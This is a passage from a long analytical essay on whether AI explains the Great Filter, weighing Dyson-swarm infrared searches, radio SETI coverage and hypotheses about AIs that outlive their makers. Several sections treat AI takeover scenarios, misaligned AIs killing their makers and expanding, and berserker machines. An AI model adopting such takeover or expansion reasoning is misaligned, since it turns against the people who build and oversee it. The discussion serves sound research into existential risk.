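According to *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, if AI could easily colonise the universe and we might be close to building it, then the filter must lie behind us. The alternative, that AI is hard, was easy to claim in 2014 but is much less convincing now that public models can do software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. But the AI in this argument must also be able to run mines and factories by itself, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when that will be possible.

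One reader of the post said that any filter means something surprising happens somewhere, so we should be slow to dismiss unlikely explanations, including the possibility that we have misunderstood astrophysics. Another thought that no self-replicating machine could survive a journey between stars, and pointed to how quickly our own spacecraft fail. A third replied that three of the five probes built to explore the outer Solar System were still working, two of them with 1970s technology. Neither side had much evidence, since a few decades of service is a short test for a machine that might have to travel for centuries.

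If travel between stars were impossible, we could no longer infer anything from the absence of alien machines in the Solar System. But an AI confined to its own planetary system could still build a Dyson swarm there, and the swarm's waste heat would reach us. The objection would then depend on how many stars astronomers have checked for such heat, and how faint a swarm they could have detected.

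## What searches for Dyson swarms and signals have ruled out

Astronomers have looked for the heat of Dyson swarms around millions of stars and in about 100,000 galaxies, but have confirmed none. The implications for the AI hypothesis depend on how much starlight a swarm must capture to be detectable.

### How a swarm would stand out

A solar collector warms up until it radiates as much power as it absorbs. If it orbits R astronomical units from its star (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the star is L times as luminous as the Sun, its temperature is roughly

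T ≈ 280 K × L^(1/4) / √R

A Dyson swarm's glow peaks at a wavelength of about 2,900/T micrometres, where T is its temperature in kelvin. A swarm at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star would be about 300 kelvin, or somewhat hotter if its parts warm one another, so it would shine most strongly at around 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared.

A swarm that captures 10% of a star's light dims the star by 10%, but nobody would notice the dimming without knowing how bright the star used to be. The swarm's heat is much easier to notice because the swarm emits it in the mid-infrared, where stars give off little of their light. If both radiate as ideal blackbodies, the swarm is about 60 times as bright as a Sun-like star at 12 micrometres.

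Warm dust can produce the same excess. Young stars have a lot of it, and collisions between asteroids or young planets can make more around older stars. A detailed spectrum could tell the two apart, because a swarm's should be smooth, without the features that silicates and other solids leave in the light from dust (*Dyson spheres on H-R diagram*, 2026). That test needs a spectrum of each star, so the large surveys have relied on brightness at a few wavelengths.

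Most of their infrared data come from NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a satellite that began mapping the whole sky in 2010. Two of its four wavelengths, 12 and 22 micrometres, suit these searches well. WISE was about 1,000 times more sensitive than IRAS, the satellite used in earlier searches.

### Galaxies full of swarms

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015), the third paper in the G-HAT series, reports the largest search of other galaxies. It covered the roughly 100,000 galaxies that WISE shows as more than points. The only earlier search of this kind had covered about a thousandth as many. The team removed image faults and crowded regions of our own Galaxy, sorted the remaining 76,000 or so sources by eye, and ended with a catalogue of 563 very red ones. From the infrared colours,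 they estimated how much of each galaxy's starlight could be coming out as waste heat.

The share could not be above 85% in any galaxy, and it could be above half in only 50. Those 50 are not good candidates for civilisations. One is Arp 220, a well-known pair of merging galaxies full of natural dust.

These thresholds are so high that the searches would have missed a galaxy in which swarms captured a third of the starlight, or one in which every red dwarf had a swarm. Red dwarfs are the most common stars, but stars smaller than the Sun produce only a tiny fraction of a galaxy's light. Griffith and colleagues partly answer this problem by reasoning that if settlement is as fast as Hart argued, most galaxies should be either empty or full, with few in between. Their argument holds if a civilisation wants all the light it can get and keeps its swarms in repair.

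### Five million stars near the Sun

Searches within our Galaxy can find much smaller projects. Griffith and colleagues describe two such searches that used older data. Richard Carrigan examined 11,000 IRAS sources and found only a few weak candidates, most of which looked like dusty stars. Jugaku and Nishimura checked 545 Sun-like stars within about 80 light-years and found no swarm close to complete.

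Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, has since searched far more stars. Its first paper, in 2022, used more than 100 million stars to set upper limits on how common partial swarms could be. The limits depend on the star's distance, how much of its light the swarm captures and the swarm's temperature. Under the strictest limit, at most about one star in 100,000 could have a swarm. The team counted every star with the right infrared excess as a possible host, so the true share could be much lower, or zero.

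The second paper, *Project Hephaistos – II* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), looked for individual candidates. It started with about 5 million stars that the European satellite Gaia had placed within 980 light-years, and kept the 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres. It compared each star with 220,745 simulated combinations of a star and a swarm, in which the swarm captured at least 10% of the star's light and had a temperature between 100 and 700 kelvin.

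About 11,000 stars matched one of the simulations reasonably well. A neural network then removed stars that lay in glowing clouds of dust. Further checks removed stars that showed signs of youth or had weak infrared signals, and the team inspected the images of the rest. Seven stars remained, all red dwarfs.

### What became of the candidates

Michael Garrett, whose paper on AI as a late filter appeared in the same year, helped to investigate them. With Tongtian Ren and Andrew Siemion, he compared their positions with radio maps of the sky. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, reported radio sources near three of the seven, which the project calls A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves at that level, so they suspected distant galaxies behind the stars. The likeliest kind was a hot dust-obscured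 galaxy, in which material falling into a giant black hole heats thick dust. Such a galaxy is faint in visible light but bright at 12 and 22 micrometres. WISE blurs everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds together, so its light would seem to come from the star. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) used sharper radio images to confirm that the radio source linked to candidate G is the active core of a galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

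The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) then settled candidates D and E, which had no radio source. *Project Hephaistos – IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At 5.6 micrometres, the star provides about 80% of the combined light. At 15 micrometres, it provides only about 2% for D and 10% for E, and the galaxy provides the rest. A swarm as warm as the one fitted by the 2024 model would be too close to its star for JWST to separate the two, so its heat would appear to come from the star. The observations showed no sign of extra heat from either star.

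*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) used existing images of the other candidates to check whether the infrared light was centred on each star or slightly to one side, and to look for faint objects next to the star.

| Candidate | Distance (light-years) | Fitted temperature | Fitted share of starlight | What follow-up found |
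|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 138 K | 8% | Radio source in line with the star, probably a galaxy |
| B | 690 | 275 K | 7% | Infrared and radio sources about 3 arcseconds away, very likely a galaxy |
| C | 720 | 187 K | 14% | Likely galaxy 3.5 arcseconds away, where the infrared light is centred |
| D | 690 | 178 K | 16% | Galaxy, seen by JWST |
| E | 900 | 180 K | 8% | Galaxy, seen by JWST |
| F | 860 | 176 K | 17% | No clear sign of a galaxy yet |
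| G | 820 | 100 K | 13% | Active galaxy, seen in radio images |

Three weaker candidates, H, I and J, were added later. H and J show marginal signs of a background galaxy, and candidate I shows none. *Project Hephaistos – III* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten stars are ordinary mature red dwarfs, so dust left over from a star's birth is an unlikely explanation.

Candidate F is therefore the only one of the original seven without a likely explanation. This is weak evidence for a swarm, because the search of existing images found no clear sign of a galaxy near D or E either, and both now have likely explanations. JWST can separate a star from a galaxy one arcsecond away, so an image of F would probably show whether a galaxy explains it.

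The 2024 team had considered background galaxies but thought they could explain only a few of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that this estimate counted too few stars. About one star in 85,000 should have a suitable galaxy close enough to contaminate WISE's measurements. The team applied this rate to about 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at 12 and 22 micrometres, which gives two or three cases. But many of the 5 million stars were too faint for WISE to detect at those wavelengths by themselves, and some may have got onto the list only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applying the rate to all 5 million gives about 60 cases. This is an overestimate, because other checks would have removed some of them, but it shows that a handful of false candidates was to be expected.

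### How far these limits go

The search does not show that fewer than one star in 5 million has a swarm, because it would have missed some swarms. It could find one only if WISE detected its heat clearly at both wavelengths, and candidate G only just met that standard. A similar swarm around a fainter red dwarf at the same distance would have been too faint. The filters would also have removed a real swarm around a star in a dusty region, or one whose heat did not fit the simple model. The search should be more complete for Sun-like stars, because a swarm that captures 10% of a brighter star's light gives off much more heat.

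The Gaia satellite's fourth catalogue, with new data on stars, was released on 2 December 2026, according to an announcement by the French national research centre (CNRS, *Gaia DR4*, 2026). It covers the first 66 months of observations, about half of what the satellite recorded. The new data should help astronomers pick out unusual stars, but Gaia does not measure mid-infrared light, so a swarm search based on the catalogue would still depend on WISE's blurred images.

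Zackrisson and colleagues expect searches to improve over the next few years through better analysis, such as checking early whether the infrared light is centred on the star. In the 2030s, the proposed PRIMA telescope could survey about a quarter of the sky with a resolution of 5 arcseconds at 24 to 45 micrometres, wavelengths suited to finding colder swarms. Another proposed telescope, GREX-PLUS, would have a finer resolution of 1 to 2 arcseconds, but at 5 to 8 micrometres, where only hot swarms are bright.

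### How little of the radio search is done

A civilisation far too small to build a visible swarm could still send a radio signal, as humanity can. But a radio search would detect it only by covering the right place, time and frequency with enough sensitivity. Astronomers call the full set of possibilities the "cosmic haystack". *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a workshop report, describes a version with nine dimensions, including the transmitter's power and central frequency.

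*The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) cites a 2010 estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues that astronomers had covered between 5 × 10⁻²⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the search space. The estimate assumed 100 billion stars, 9 billion narrow channels between 1 and 10 gigahertz, and transmitters as strong as the one at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. If the search space were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have sampled between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar reached a similar conclusion in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), comparing the searched part to a large hot tub or small swimming pool of ocean water.

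Tarter's estimate varies widely because the transmitter could last anywhere from 100 years to 3 billion. A short-lived transmitter is less likely to have been on while anyone was listening, so the smallest figure, little more than a drop of water, applies to a lifetime of 100 years, which is roughly what Garrett proposes.

The probability that we would have missed everyone depends on how common transmitters are, as well as on these fractions. One bucket of seawater would be enough to find fish if every bucket held a few. The radio silence is therefore evidence against a Galaxy crowded with strong, long-lived transmitters, but it is almost no evidence for or against civilisations that transmit for a century or two and then stop.

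When Ren and colleagues used radio telescopes to image the galaxy behind swarm candidate G, they detected nothing from the star itself at 1.5 or 5 gigahertz. The galaxy explains the infrared excess, so there is no longer any special reason to expect a signal from that star.

### A civilisation that fails at K = 1.5

Suppose AI ends a civilisation that has reached K = 1.5 on Sagan's scale. Such a civilisation uses 10²¹ watts, about 50 million times as much power as humanity does today. If it gets this power from sunlight at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, even perfect collectors would need an area about 1,400 times the Earth's surface. They would still capture only 2.6 millionths of the star's light. The 2024 search looked for swarms that capture at least 10%, about 38,000 times as much.

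A better telescope would not help much. The civilisation's waste heat would make the star about 0.15% brighter at 12 micrometres. To notice the difference, astronomers would have to know the star's natural brightness more precisely than that, and JWST's brightness measurements have a calibration uncertainty of about 2%.

Even if someone detected an excess of a few millionths, a little natural dust would be the obvious explanation. The nearby red dwarf GJ 581 has a disc of cold debris that gives off about one ten-thousandth of the star's light, roughly 40 times the share in this example. Korn and colleagues note that WISE could not detect this disc. Astronomers found it with Herschel, a space telescope that worked at longer wavelengths.

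With the growth rates from the section on timing, we can work out how long a civilisation would stay below the 10% threshold.

| Power | K | Share of a Sun-like star's light | Years from humanity's present power at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ W | 1.0 | 3 parts in 100 billion | 310 | 24 |
| 10²¹ W | 1.5 | 2.6 parts in a million | 900 | 68 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ W | 1.96 | 10% | 1,430 | 108 |
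| 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 2.06 | 100% | 1,540 | 117 |

If a civilisation's energy use grew by 2% a year, AI would have more than 1,400 years to destroy it before the Hephaistos search could have found its swarm. At 30% a year, AI would still have over a century. A civilisation around a red dwarf would reach the detection threshold sooner, because the star gives off less light. If the star had 3% of the Sun's luminosity, a swarm that captured 10% of its light would correspond to K = 1.8.

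The infrared surveys therefore provide no direct evidence about civilisations that fail at humanity's stage, at Type I or halfway to Type II, but they do count against scenarios in which AI or its makers often capture a large share of a star's light and keep doing so.

### How long an abandoned swarm would last

AI might also destroy a civilisation after it has built a swarm. The dead collectors would still absorb starlight and give off heat, so the ruin would be visible at first. In *Ground to Dust* (2025), the Oxford astronomer Brian Lacki calculated how long it could stay visible.

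The danger is collisions. To catch light going in every direction, the collectors need orbits tilted at many different angles, and where those orbits cross, the collectors meet at tens of kilometres per second. Each crash produces many fragments, each of which can destroy another collector. If the orbits are completely mixed up, the average time before a given collector is hit is roughly

t ≈ P / (2πF)

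where P is the time one orbit takes and F is the share of the star's light that the swarm captures. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, t is about two months. The swarm as a whole would go much faster, in two or three days on Lacki's estimate, because the first crashes fill it with fragments.

Sensible builders would keep the orbits apart, for example by arranging the collectors in separate belts that never cross. The swarm would then survive until something disturbed the belts. In our Solar System, the main disturbance would come from Jupiter. If a circular orbit inside the orbit of a planet like Jupiter is tilted more than about 39 degrees from the planet's, the planet gradually stretches it and then brings it down among the less tilted orbits. Lacki finds that this would destroy an abandoned swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand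 years. Starlight also pushes unevenly on the collectors, which could disturb them over a similar period.

A swarm could avoid the worst of Jupiter's effect by keeping all its orbits within 39 degrees of the planet's orbital plane. Such a band could still intercept up to 63% of the Sun's light. But the belts in a dense swarm lie so close together that even the smaller disturbances that remain could start a cascade of collisions.

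Lacki thinks ruins would last longest around single stars without giant planets, particularly small stars, and either very close to the star or very far from it. A later paper, *Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026), suggests that very cold swarms may dominate the surviving ruins, but the Hephaistos search would have missed swarms below 100 kelvin. Sparse swarms also last longer than dense ones. By the formula above, the collectors in the K = 1.5 example would go about 60,000 years between collisions even with their orbits fully mixed, but nobody could see that swarm anyway.

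These lifetimes greatly weaken the limits that surveys can place on dead civilisations. Suppose that every star has hosted one large swarm at some random time in the past 10 billion years, and that each swarm stayed visible for 300,000 years after its builders abandoned it. Only about one star in 33,000 would have a visible ruin today, or 150 of the 5 million stars in the Hephaistos sample. If the search would have detected any visible ruin, and every candidate turns out to be a galaxy, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of stars have ever hosted such a swarm. That limit would still allow up to 5 billion swarms in a Galaxy of 250 billion stars.

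If swarms are instead kept in repair and last for billions of years, the same result would limit them to fewer than about one star in 1.7 million. An AI that outlived its makers could do the repairs. Lacki imagines robots that collect the wreckage and build new collectors from it, using the pressure of starlight to keep the orbits apart. The search is therefore much better evidence against AIs that build and maintain swarms than against civilisations that build swarms and then collapse along with their machines.

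The same problem affects searches of other galaxies. A civilisation might take 1 to 100 million years to spread across a galaxy, while most of its swarms would fall apart within a few million years of being abandoned. If every settlement eventually collapsed, swarms might never fill the galaxy all at once. The galaxy would have only a thin moving front of them, far below the 50% that Griffith and colleagues could rule out in most galaxies. Lacki asks whether a Type III civilisation could have filled our own Galaxy a billion years ago and vanished. He thinks the last trace of a swarm may be microscopic dust, which starlight blows out of the system and which might eventually settle on worlds like the Moon.

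### Whether astronomers could recognise an AI collapse

A search that finds no Dyson swarm around a star cannot show why there isn't one. The star would look the same if AI had destroyed a civilisation there at K = 1.5, if the civilisation had stopped growing to protect its climate, or if life there had never evolved beyond bacteria.

If astronomers found the ruins of a Dyson swarm, seen as a dense cloud of artificial fragments around an old star, they could infer that its builders had survived long enough to develop advanced automation, and that neither the builders nor their machines were still maintaining it. One such ruin would count against the idea that AI nearly always destroys civilisations before they can build on that scale, but it would not show whether AI, war or disease had caused the later collapse.

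An intact swarm would suggest that someone or something was still maintaining it, but astronomers could not tell from its heat whether that was its builders or an AI that had killed them.

Some kinds of collapse might leave a trace on the planet. A future telescope might in principle find industrial gases on a planet made too hot for life by a climate disaster like the one Vermeer's team at RAND described. It would have to observe the planet within the hundreds or thousands of years that the gases last, and astronomers could not tell from the gases whether an AI or the inhabitants had released them.

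Astronomers would probably need information from the civilisations themselves to identify AI as the cause. A message might describe what was happening, or several civilisations might reveal in their broadcasts that they were building advanced AI and then all fall silent soon afterwards. Even then, they might have gone silent because they had switched to a better technology than radio, as Garrett suggested in 2025.

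## Whether a surviving AI might stay at home or expand unseen

An AI that outlived its makers might still escape detection in infrared surveys if it stayed at its home star, hid, or spread through the Galaxy using very little power. If nearly all surviving AIs did one of these things, the chance that an AI which replaces its makers expands visibly (v) would be close to zero. The familiar takeover scenario would then be consistent with the absence of visible civilisations.

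An AI that stayed at home or expanded unseen would exist for millions or billions of years, unlike one that halted soon after winning. Most of its reasons for keeping quiet would apply equally to an AI that served its makers well. This helps the misaligned-AI explanation, which also requires civilisations that survive their AI to stay out of sight. But the silence would then depend on what advanced AIs want, and we could infer almost nothing from it about whether they kill their makers.

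### Machines with no urge to spread

The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that people who expect aliens to spread may be generalising from living things. They think machines may overtake humans within a century or two and then last for billions of years, perhaps in deep space, since machines need neither air nor liquid water. Natural selection favoured competitiveness in our ancestors, but Rees and Livio expect it to play no part in the development of these machines, which therefore "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might live quietly and think.

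This is a fair warning against picturing an AI as an ambitious human. But the usual reason to expect expansion is instrumental convergence, which comes from an AI's goals and doesn't depend on an inherited drive. Rees and Livio also think we will be unable to understand the motives of such machines, so a contemplative life is no safer a guess than any other.

Natural selection could also return. It needs only things that copy themselves, with inherited differences that affect how many copies they make. Suppose 999 in 1,000 AIs stay at home, while the other one and all its descendants keep sending copies of themselves to other stars. After ten doublings, the travelling AIs would outnumber those that stayed at home.

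*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) accepts that AIs could evolve, but argues that evolution would push them towards cooperation, as it has pushed living things. It also suggests that diminishing returns could explain the paradox. An AI that is already safe and rich may gain little from another star. That is plausible for goals where extra resources eventually add little, but even a small gain can be worth pursuing if the AI gives up less to get it.

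*We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply to Rees and Livio that rules out quiet, long-lived machines. According to the reply, either runaway AI destroys itself along with its makers, or humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to get this far. The writer thinks the evidence from Earth and planetary science favours the second possibility.

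Writing in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant in May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov gave a different reason for staying at home. As the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev summarises the argument in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, civilisations hand more of their biggest decisions to AI as they become too complex for their members to manage. If the main motives for settling the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would drop the project. Popov's argument doesn't require a takeover, since the AI only has to give advice that its makers follow.

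Human spaceflight offers some support for this. The United States stopped landing people on the Moon soon after winning the race there, but it kept sending robots to the planets because they were cheap and scientists wanted the results. Ivliev makes a similar distinction. A rational AI might see no point in an empire and still want instruments near other stars, or a backup copy of everything it knows. Whether expansion is rational depends on the goal, and Popov's argument covers only goals that an AI would find silly.

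A third possibility is John Smart's "transcension hypothesis" of 2012, which proposes that advanced civilisations move towards ever denser and more efficient computing and lose interest in outer space. The best argument for this idea is that the speed of light would make distant colonies almost useless to an AI that wanted to think quickly as a single mind. A signal crosses a computer the size of the Earth in about 0.04 seconds but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star.

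Backups elsewhere would still be useful as insurance against a disaster at home. Ivliev points out that inward computing rules them out only if it is the better use of every unit of resources. That would require an AI that faces no such risk or doesn't care about its long-term future.

One advantage of the stay-at-home explanation is that it doesn't require AIs to use little energy. Even if the Hephaistos search limits well-maintained swarms to about one star in 1.7 million, nearly 150,000 could still exist in our Galaxy. Each AI could therefore capture most of its own star's light without astronomers having found any yet, as long as it never spread to other stars.

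### Waiting for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that advanced civilisations are inactive now because they can get far more computing out of their resources later. The paper calls this aestivation, the biological term for the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

The argument starts from a law of physics known as Landauer's limit. Computers have to erase information, if only to correct errors, and erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least

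E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The coldest place to dump the resulting heat will eventually be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. This is now at about 3 kelvin, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will level off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a joule will then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. By that time, the mass of the Earth turned into energy could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe now.

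An AI would be unusually well suited to such a wait because it could pause itself and experience the trillion years as an instant. Sandberg and his co-authors argue that it might leave the stars alone, since a typical star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its lifetime. An AI that could later convert matter directly into energy would lose little by letting stars shine. It would lose more to black holes, which lock up about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars. The hypothesis therefore predicts that sleeping civilisations would suppress the formation of very massive stars, which leave black holes behind, but astronomers see plenty of these stars.

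The sleepers in this account spread out to secure their raw materials before they go dormant. Sandberg and colleagues concede that civilisations that slept at home might be common, but these would not explain the silence because they would do nothing to stop more impatient civilisations from becoming visible.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) published a rebuttal, *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Erasing a bit moves disorder from the computer's memory to somewhere else. Sandberg and his co-authors assumed that this disorder has to go into the background radiation, but the present universe has many other places to put it.

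Take a hot object and a cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, and the engine can pump disorder out of the memory into the colder object. This can go on until both objects reach the same temperature. The largest number of bits that a given stock of matter can erase in this way is

N = (S_max − S) / ln 2

where S is the matter's entropy, a measure of its disorder in units of k, and S_max is the most entropy it could hold with the same energy. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so an AI gains nothing by waiting.

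Waiting becomes worthwhile only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all the differences within it. Even then, it could trap some background radiation in large empty containers and exploit that too. The container walls would require matter, so the cooling sky is another reason to take over as much matter as possible.

The rebuttal uses a simplified model of the background radiation, and Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether the incentive to wait would survive a more realistic one. Their main point requires only that the universe still contains many hot and cold objects, which we can observe. That point also undermines the reason for leaving the stars alone, because a star shining into empty space uses up a temperature difference that an AI could have exploited. Bennett and colleagues joke that a powerful civilisation might keep a few stars as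 public art, but we see far more than a few.

### Hiding from other AIs

An AI might also keep quiet for fear of attack. The "dark forest" hypothesis is named after a novel by Liu Cixin that compares civilisations to hunters in a forest who shoot at anything they hear. The economist Wim Naudé applies it to alien AI in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The reasoning is that civilisations so far apart can never be sure of one another's intentions, and a harmless one may suddenly make a technological leap and become dangerous. So it may be safest to stay silent, and to destroy anyone you discover before they can destroy you.

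Naudé presents this as a game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast. If it does, an alien civilisation hears the broadcast and can reply, stay silent or strike. Both sides get a payoff of zero unless the aliens strike, in which case Earth gets −1 and the aliens get a positive payoff because they have removed a possible future attacker. Earth therefore never gains by broadcasting, and a civilisation that hears a broadcast does best to strike.

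The game's payoffs guarantee this conclusion, because contact is worth nothing and a strike always succeeds and loses the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that friendly contact is worth b, that removing a rival is worth g, and that an attacker loses k by striking, which includes the risk of revealing its location to a third party. Aliens should then strike only if g is greater than b + k. Naudé mentions the risk of exposure, but it is not included in the game.

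Hiding would also require an AI to give up most of its star's energy, because it can turn off its radios but cannot avoid giving off waste heat. It might accept that if it feared rivals enough, but fear of rivals is also a reason to expand. Miller and Felton argued in a 2017 paper, quoted by Naudé, that even a peaceful species should expect an imperialistic one to evolve somewhere, and that settling the surrounding stars would be a sensible defence. An AI with only one home is the easiest to kill, so fear seems more likely to lead to discreet expansion than to none.

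Staying silent would not hide a living planet. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and a good enough telescope on another world could have detected it throughout that time. Anyone who wanted to prevent rivals from emerging would not need to wait for a broadcast.

In the berserker hypothesis, such hunters are self-replicating machines that destroy life or technology wherever they find it. The name comes from Fred Saberhagen's science fiction. The "competitive AI offspring" that Bailey proposed as a filter would be berserkers. Berserkers need not build Dyson swarms, so their existence would be consistent with the infrared surveys, and they would explain why nobody else builds swarms. Naudé describes a method that needs fewer resources, in which a hostile AI broadcasts code that infects any computer that downloads it, or plans for a bomb disguised as something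 useful. But astronomers could detect such a broadcast.

The main evidence against berserkers is that we exist. Earth has shown signs of life for about 200 times as long as a machine travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take to cross the Galaxy, and sterilising a planet of microbes would have been easier and safer than waiting for its inhabitants to invent nuclear weapons and AI. Berserkers could have spared Earth if they target only technology, but the hypothesis needs that extra assumption to fit the evidence. The lack of an attack in response to our radio signals proves little, because even from a base ten light-years away, a machine travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need 1,000 years to arrive.

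### Spreading without anyone noticing

Perhaps AIs expand, but so sparingly that nobody sees them. Ivliev expects an AI with self-sustaining industry in space to send out small probes carrying instruments, archives and perhaps genomes. The probes would hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and make only a few copies of themselves. They could rely on partial copying, repairs and spare parts instead of copying themselves perfectly.

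Such probes would take very little energy to launch. The energy needed to get a 10-kilogram probe up to speed is ½mv², which gives the following figures. The third column compares them with humanity's energy supply in 2025.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy for a 10 kg probe | Time the world takes to use as much | Time to travel 100 light-years | Time to cross the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
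| 1% | 4.5 × 10¹³ J | 2.4 seconds | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
| 10% | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ J | 4 minutes | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

These figures leave out losses at launch and the means to stop on arrival. Even if those raised the energy needed a thousandfold, a slow probe would take only as much energy as the world now uses in 40 minutes.

Ivliev sums up the case for sending them in a short condition:

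pV > c

Here p is the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its total energy that the backups would use. Suppose that a civilisation at Type I on Sagan's scale launches one slow probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. The launches would use about one part in 7 billion of its energy over that time. If it valued its survival as highly as everything else it could do with all its energy over those years, a one in 7 billion chance of disaster would be enough to justify the probes.

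The condition leaves out the danger from the probes. An AI that sent a capable copy of itself 100 light-years away would have to wait 200 years for a reply to any message. By then, the copy might have changed its goals and become a rival. If d is the expected harm from this, the condition becomes pV > c + d, and d could be much larger than c. An AI that had overthrown its own makers would have particular reason to worry about this.

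That may be the best reason for a misaligned AI to stay at home, though the AI could avoid the risk by sending something too simple to rebel, such as an archive or a telescope. Ivliev proposes limiting how often the probes can copy themselves and building in checks and shutdown conditions. He notes that Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that probes without such limits could infect the Galaxy.

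Ivliev's paper makes the fullest case for quiet AIs, but it uses quiet expansion only to explain why a successful civilisation might not produce waste heat on the scale of a galaxy. That leaves the question of why nobody has found a probe here. Ivliev considers that the probes may be too sparse or too well hidden, or that ethical rules forbid them everywhere, but he thinks it more likely that no old, stable civilisation with this kind of industry ever arose within reach of us. He therefore places the Great Filter before the stage at which civilisations send out probes, and AI disasters could be part of it.

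### Whether one exception would spoil the explanation

An explanation based on what AIs choose to do can fail if a single AI chooses differently. Sandberg and colleagues raise this objection to their own hypothesis. Even if sleeping were rational for every civilisation, some might not be rational, and one unusual civilisation, or one group within it, would be enough to break the silence. Ivliev makes the same argument against Popov and Smart. Most AIs may see no point in leaving home, but one old AI that disagreed could seed a large part of the Galaxy in a few million years.

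An AI that rules alone has no dissenters, which makes part of this problem easier. Sandberg and his co-authors rely on this kind of unity when they assume that sleeping civilisations have solved their internal disagreements. But unity within each civilisation would not make separate AIs agree with each other. Different species would have built them, and any that were misaligned would have goals that nobody had chosen. The main thing we could expect them to share is a use for more energy and matter, which is a reason to expand.

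It is plausible that every surviving AI stayed at home only if there have been few of them. If three had ever survived their makers, and each had an independent 80% chance of staying at home, there would be a 51% chance that all three did. With thirty, the chance falls to about one in 800. But if there have been few, something else must explain why so few AIs got that far, and that would account for most of the Great Filter.

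The first AI to expand might forcibly stop all the others from becoming visible, so only one AI would have to behave unusually. This is the strongest feature of the berserker hypothesis. Sandberg and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which we live inside the territory of an old civilisation that enforces the rules. However, the enforcer's territory would have to be very large to explain why astronomers have found no galaxies full of swarms among the 100,000 they have checked. The enforcer must also have allowed humanity to appear. Sandberg and colleagues accept that such a civilisation would eventually have to limit our technology or bring us into its system, so on this view we should expect an intervention before we build much in space.

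Quiet expansion also requires AIs to behave alike, since some can stay at home but all those that travel have to be frugal. If one traveller used all the energy it could reach, infrared surveys would detect it once it had converted most of a galaxy. Ivliev avoids this problem near us only because he concludes that there were probably no travellers.

### Looking for probes in the Solar System

A search for probes could test for quiet expansion, which a search for waste heat cannot do. Ivliev suggests looking on the Moon, on asteroids, in stable orbits and on the bodies of the outer Solar System, where a small artefact could last for a very long time. Most of these places have not been searched, but Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) reports that AI models have already identified human-made debris in images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter.

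Lunar images are a good place to start, but they would miss the probes that Ivliev describes. The orbiter's sharpest pictures have pixels about half a metre across, and a 10-kilogram probe might not fill even one. Impacts also slowly bury whatever lies on the surface. The self-replicating probes that Ellery studies should be easier to find, because a machine that copies itself has to dig up and refine local material, and a mine is much larger than a probe. Covering the whole Moon at half a metre per pixel takes about 150 trillion pixels, so it makes sense to use AI for the search.

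How much we could learn from finding no probes depends on what share of stars they would have reached. Ivliev estimates that a cautious programme would produce between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. If it stopped there, with one probe per star, it would have reached between one star in 250,000 and one in 250. A perfect search of the Solar System that found nothing would then be almost no evidence against such a programme, but it would be strong evidence against an AI that had sent a probe to every star. That kind of AI is the main worry for anyone who thinks that expansion takes few resources and that AIs usually seek more of them.

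A single confirmed probe would show that some civilisation, or its AI, got as far as launching machines between the stars. We could estimate the launch date from the probe's age, and if it carried an archive, we might also learn what had happened to its makers.

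## How reliable the filter would have to be

A single civilisation that expands can become visible, so AI would have to stop nearly all civilisations from becoming visible to explain why we see none. The more civilisations there have been, the closer to perfect the filter has to be.

### One escape in a hundred million

On Garrett's inputs, a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy about once a century, which makes 10⁸ of them in ten billion years. Let q be the chance that a civilisation escapes silent collapse, so that it or its AI expands visibly. If M civilisations have had the chance, the probability that none expanded is

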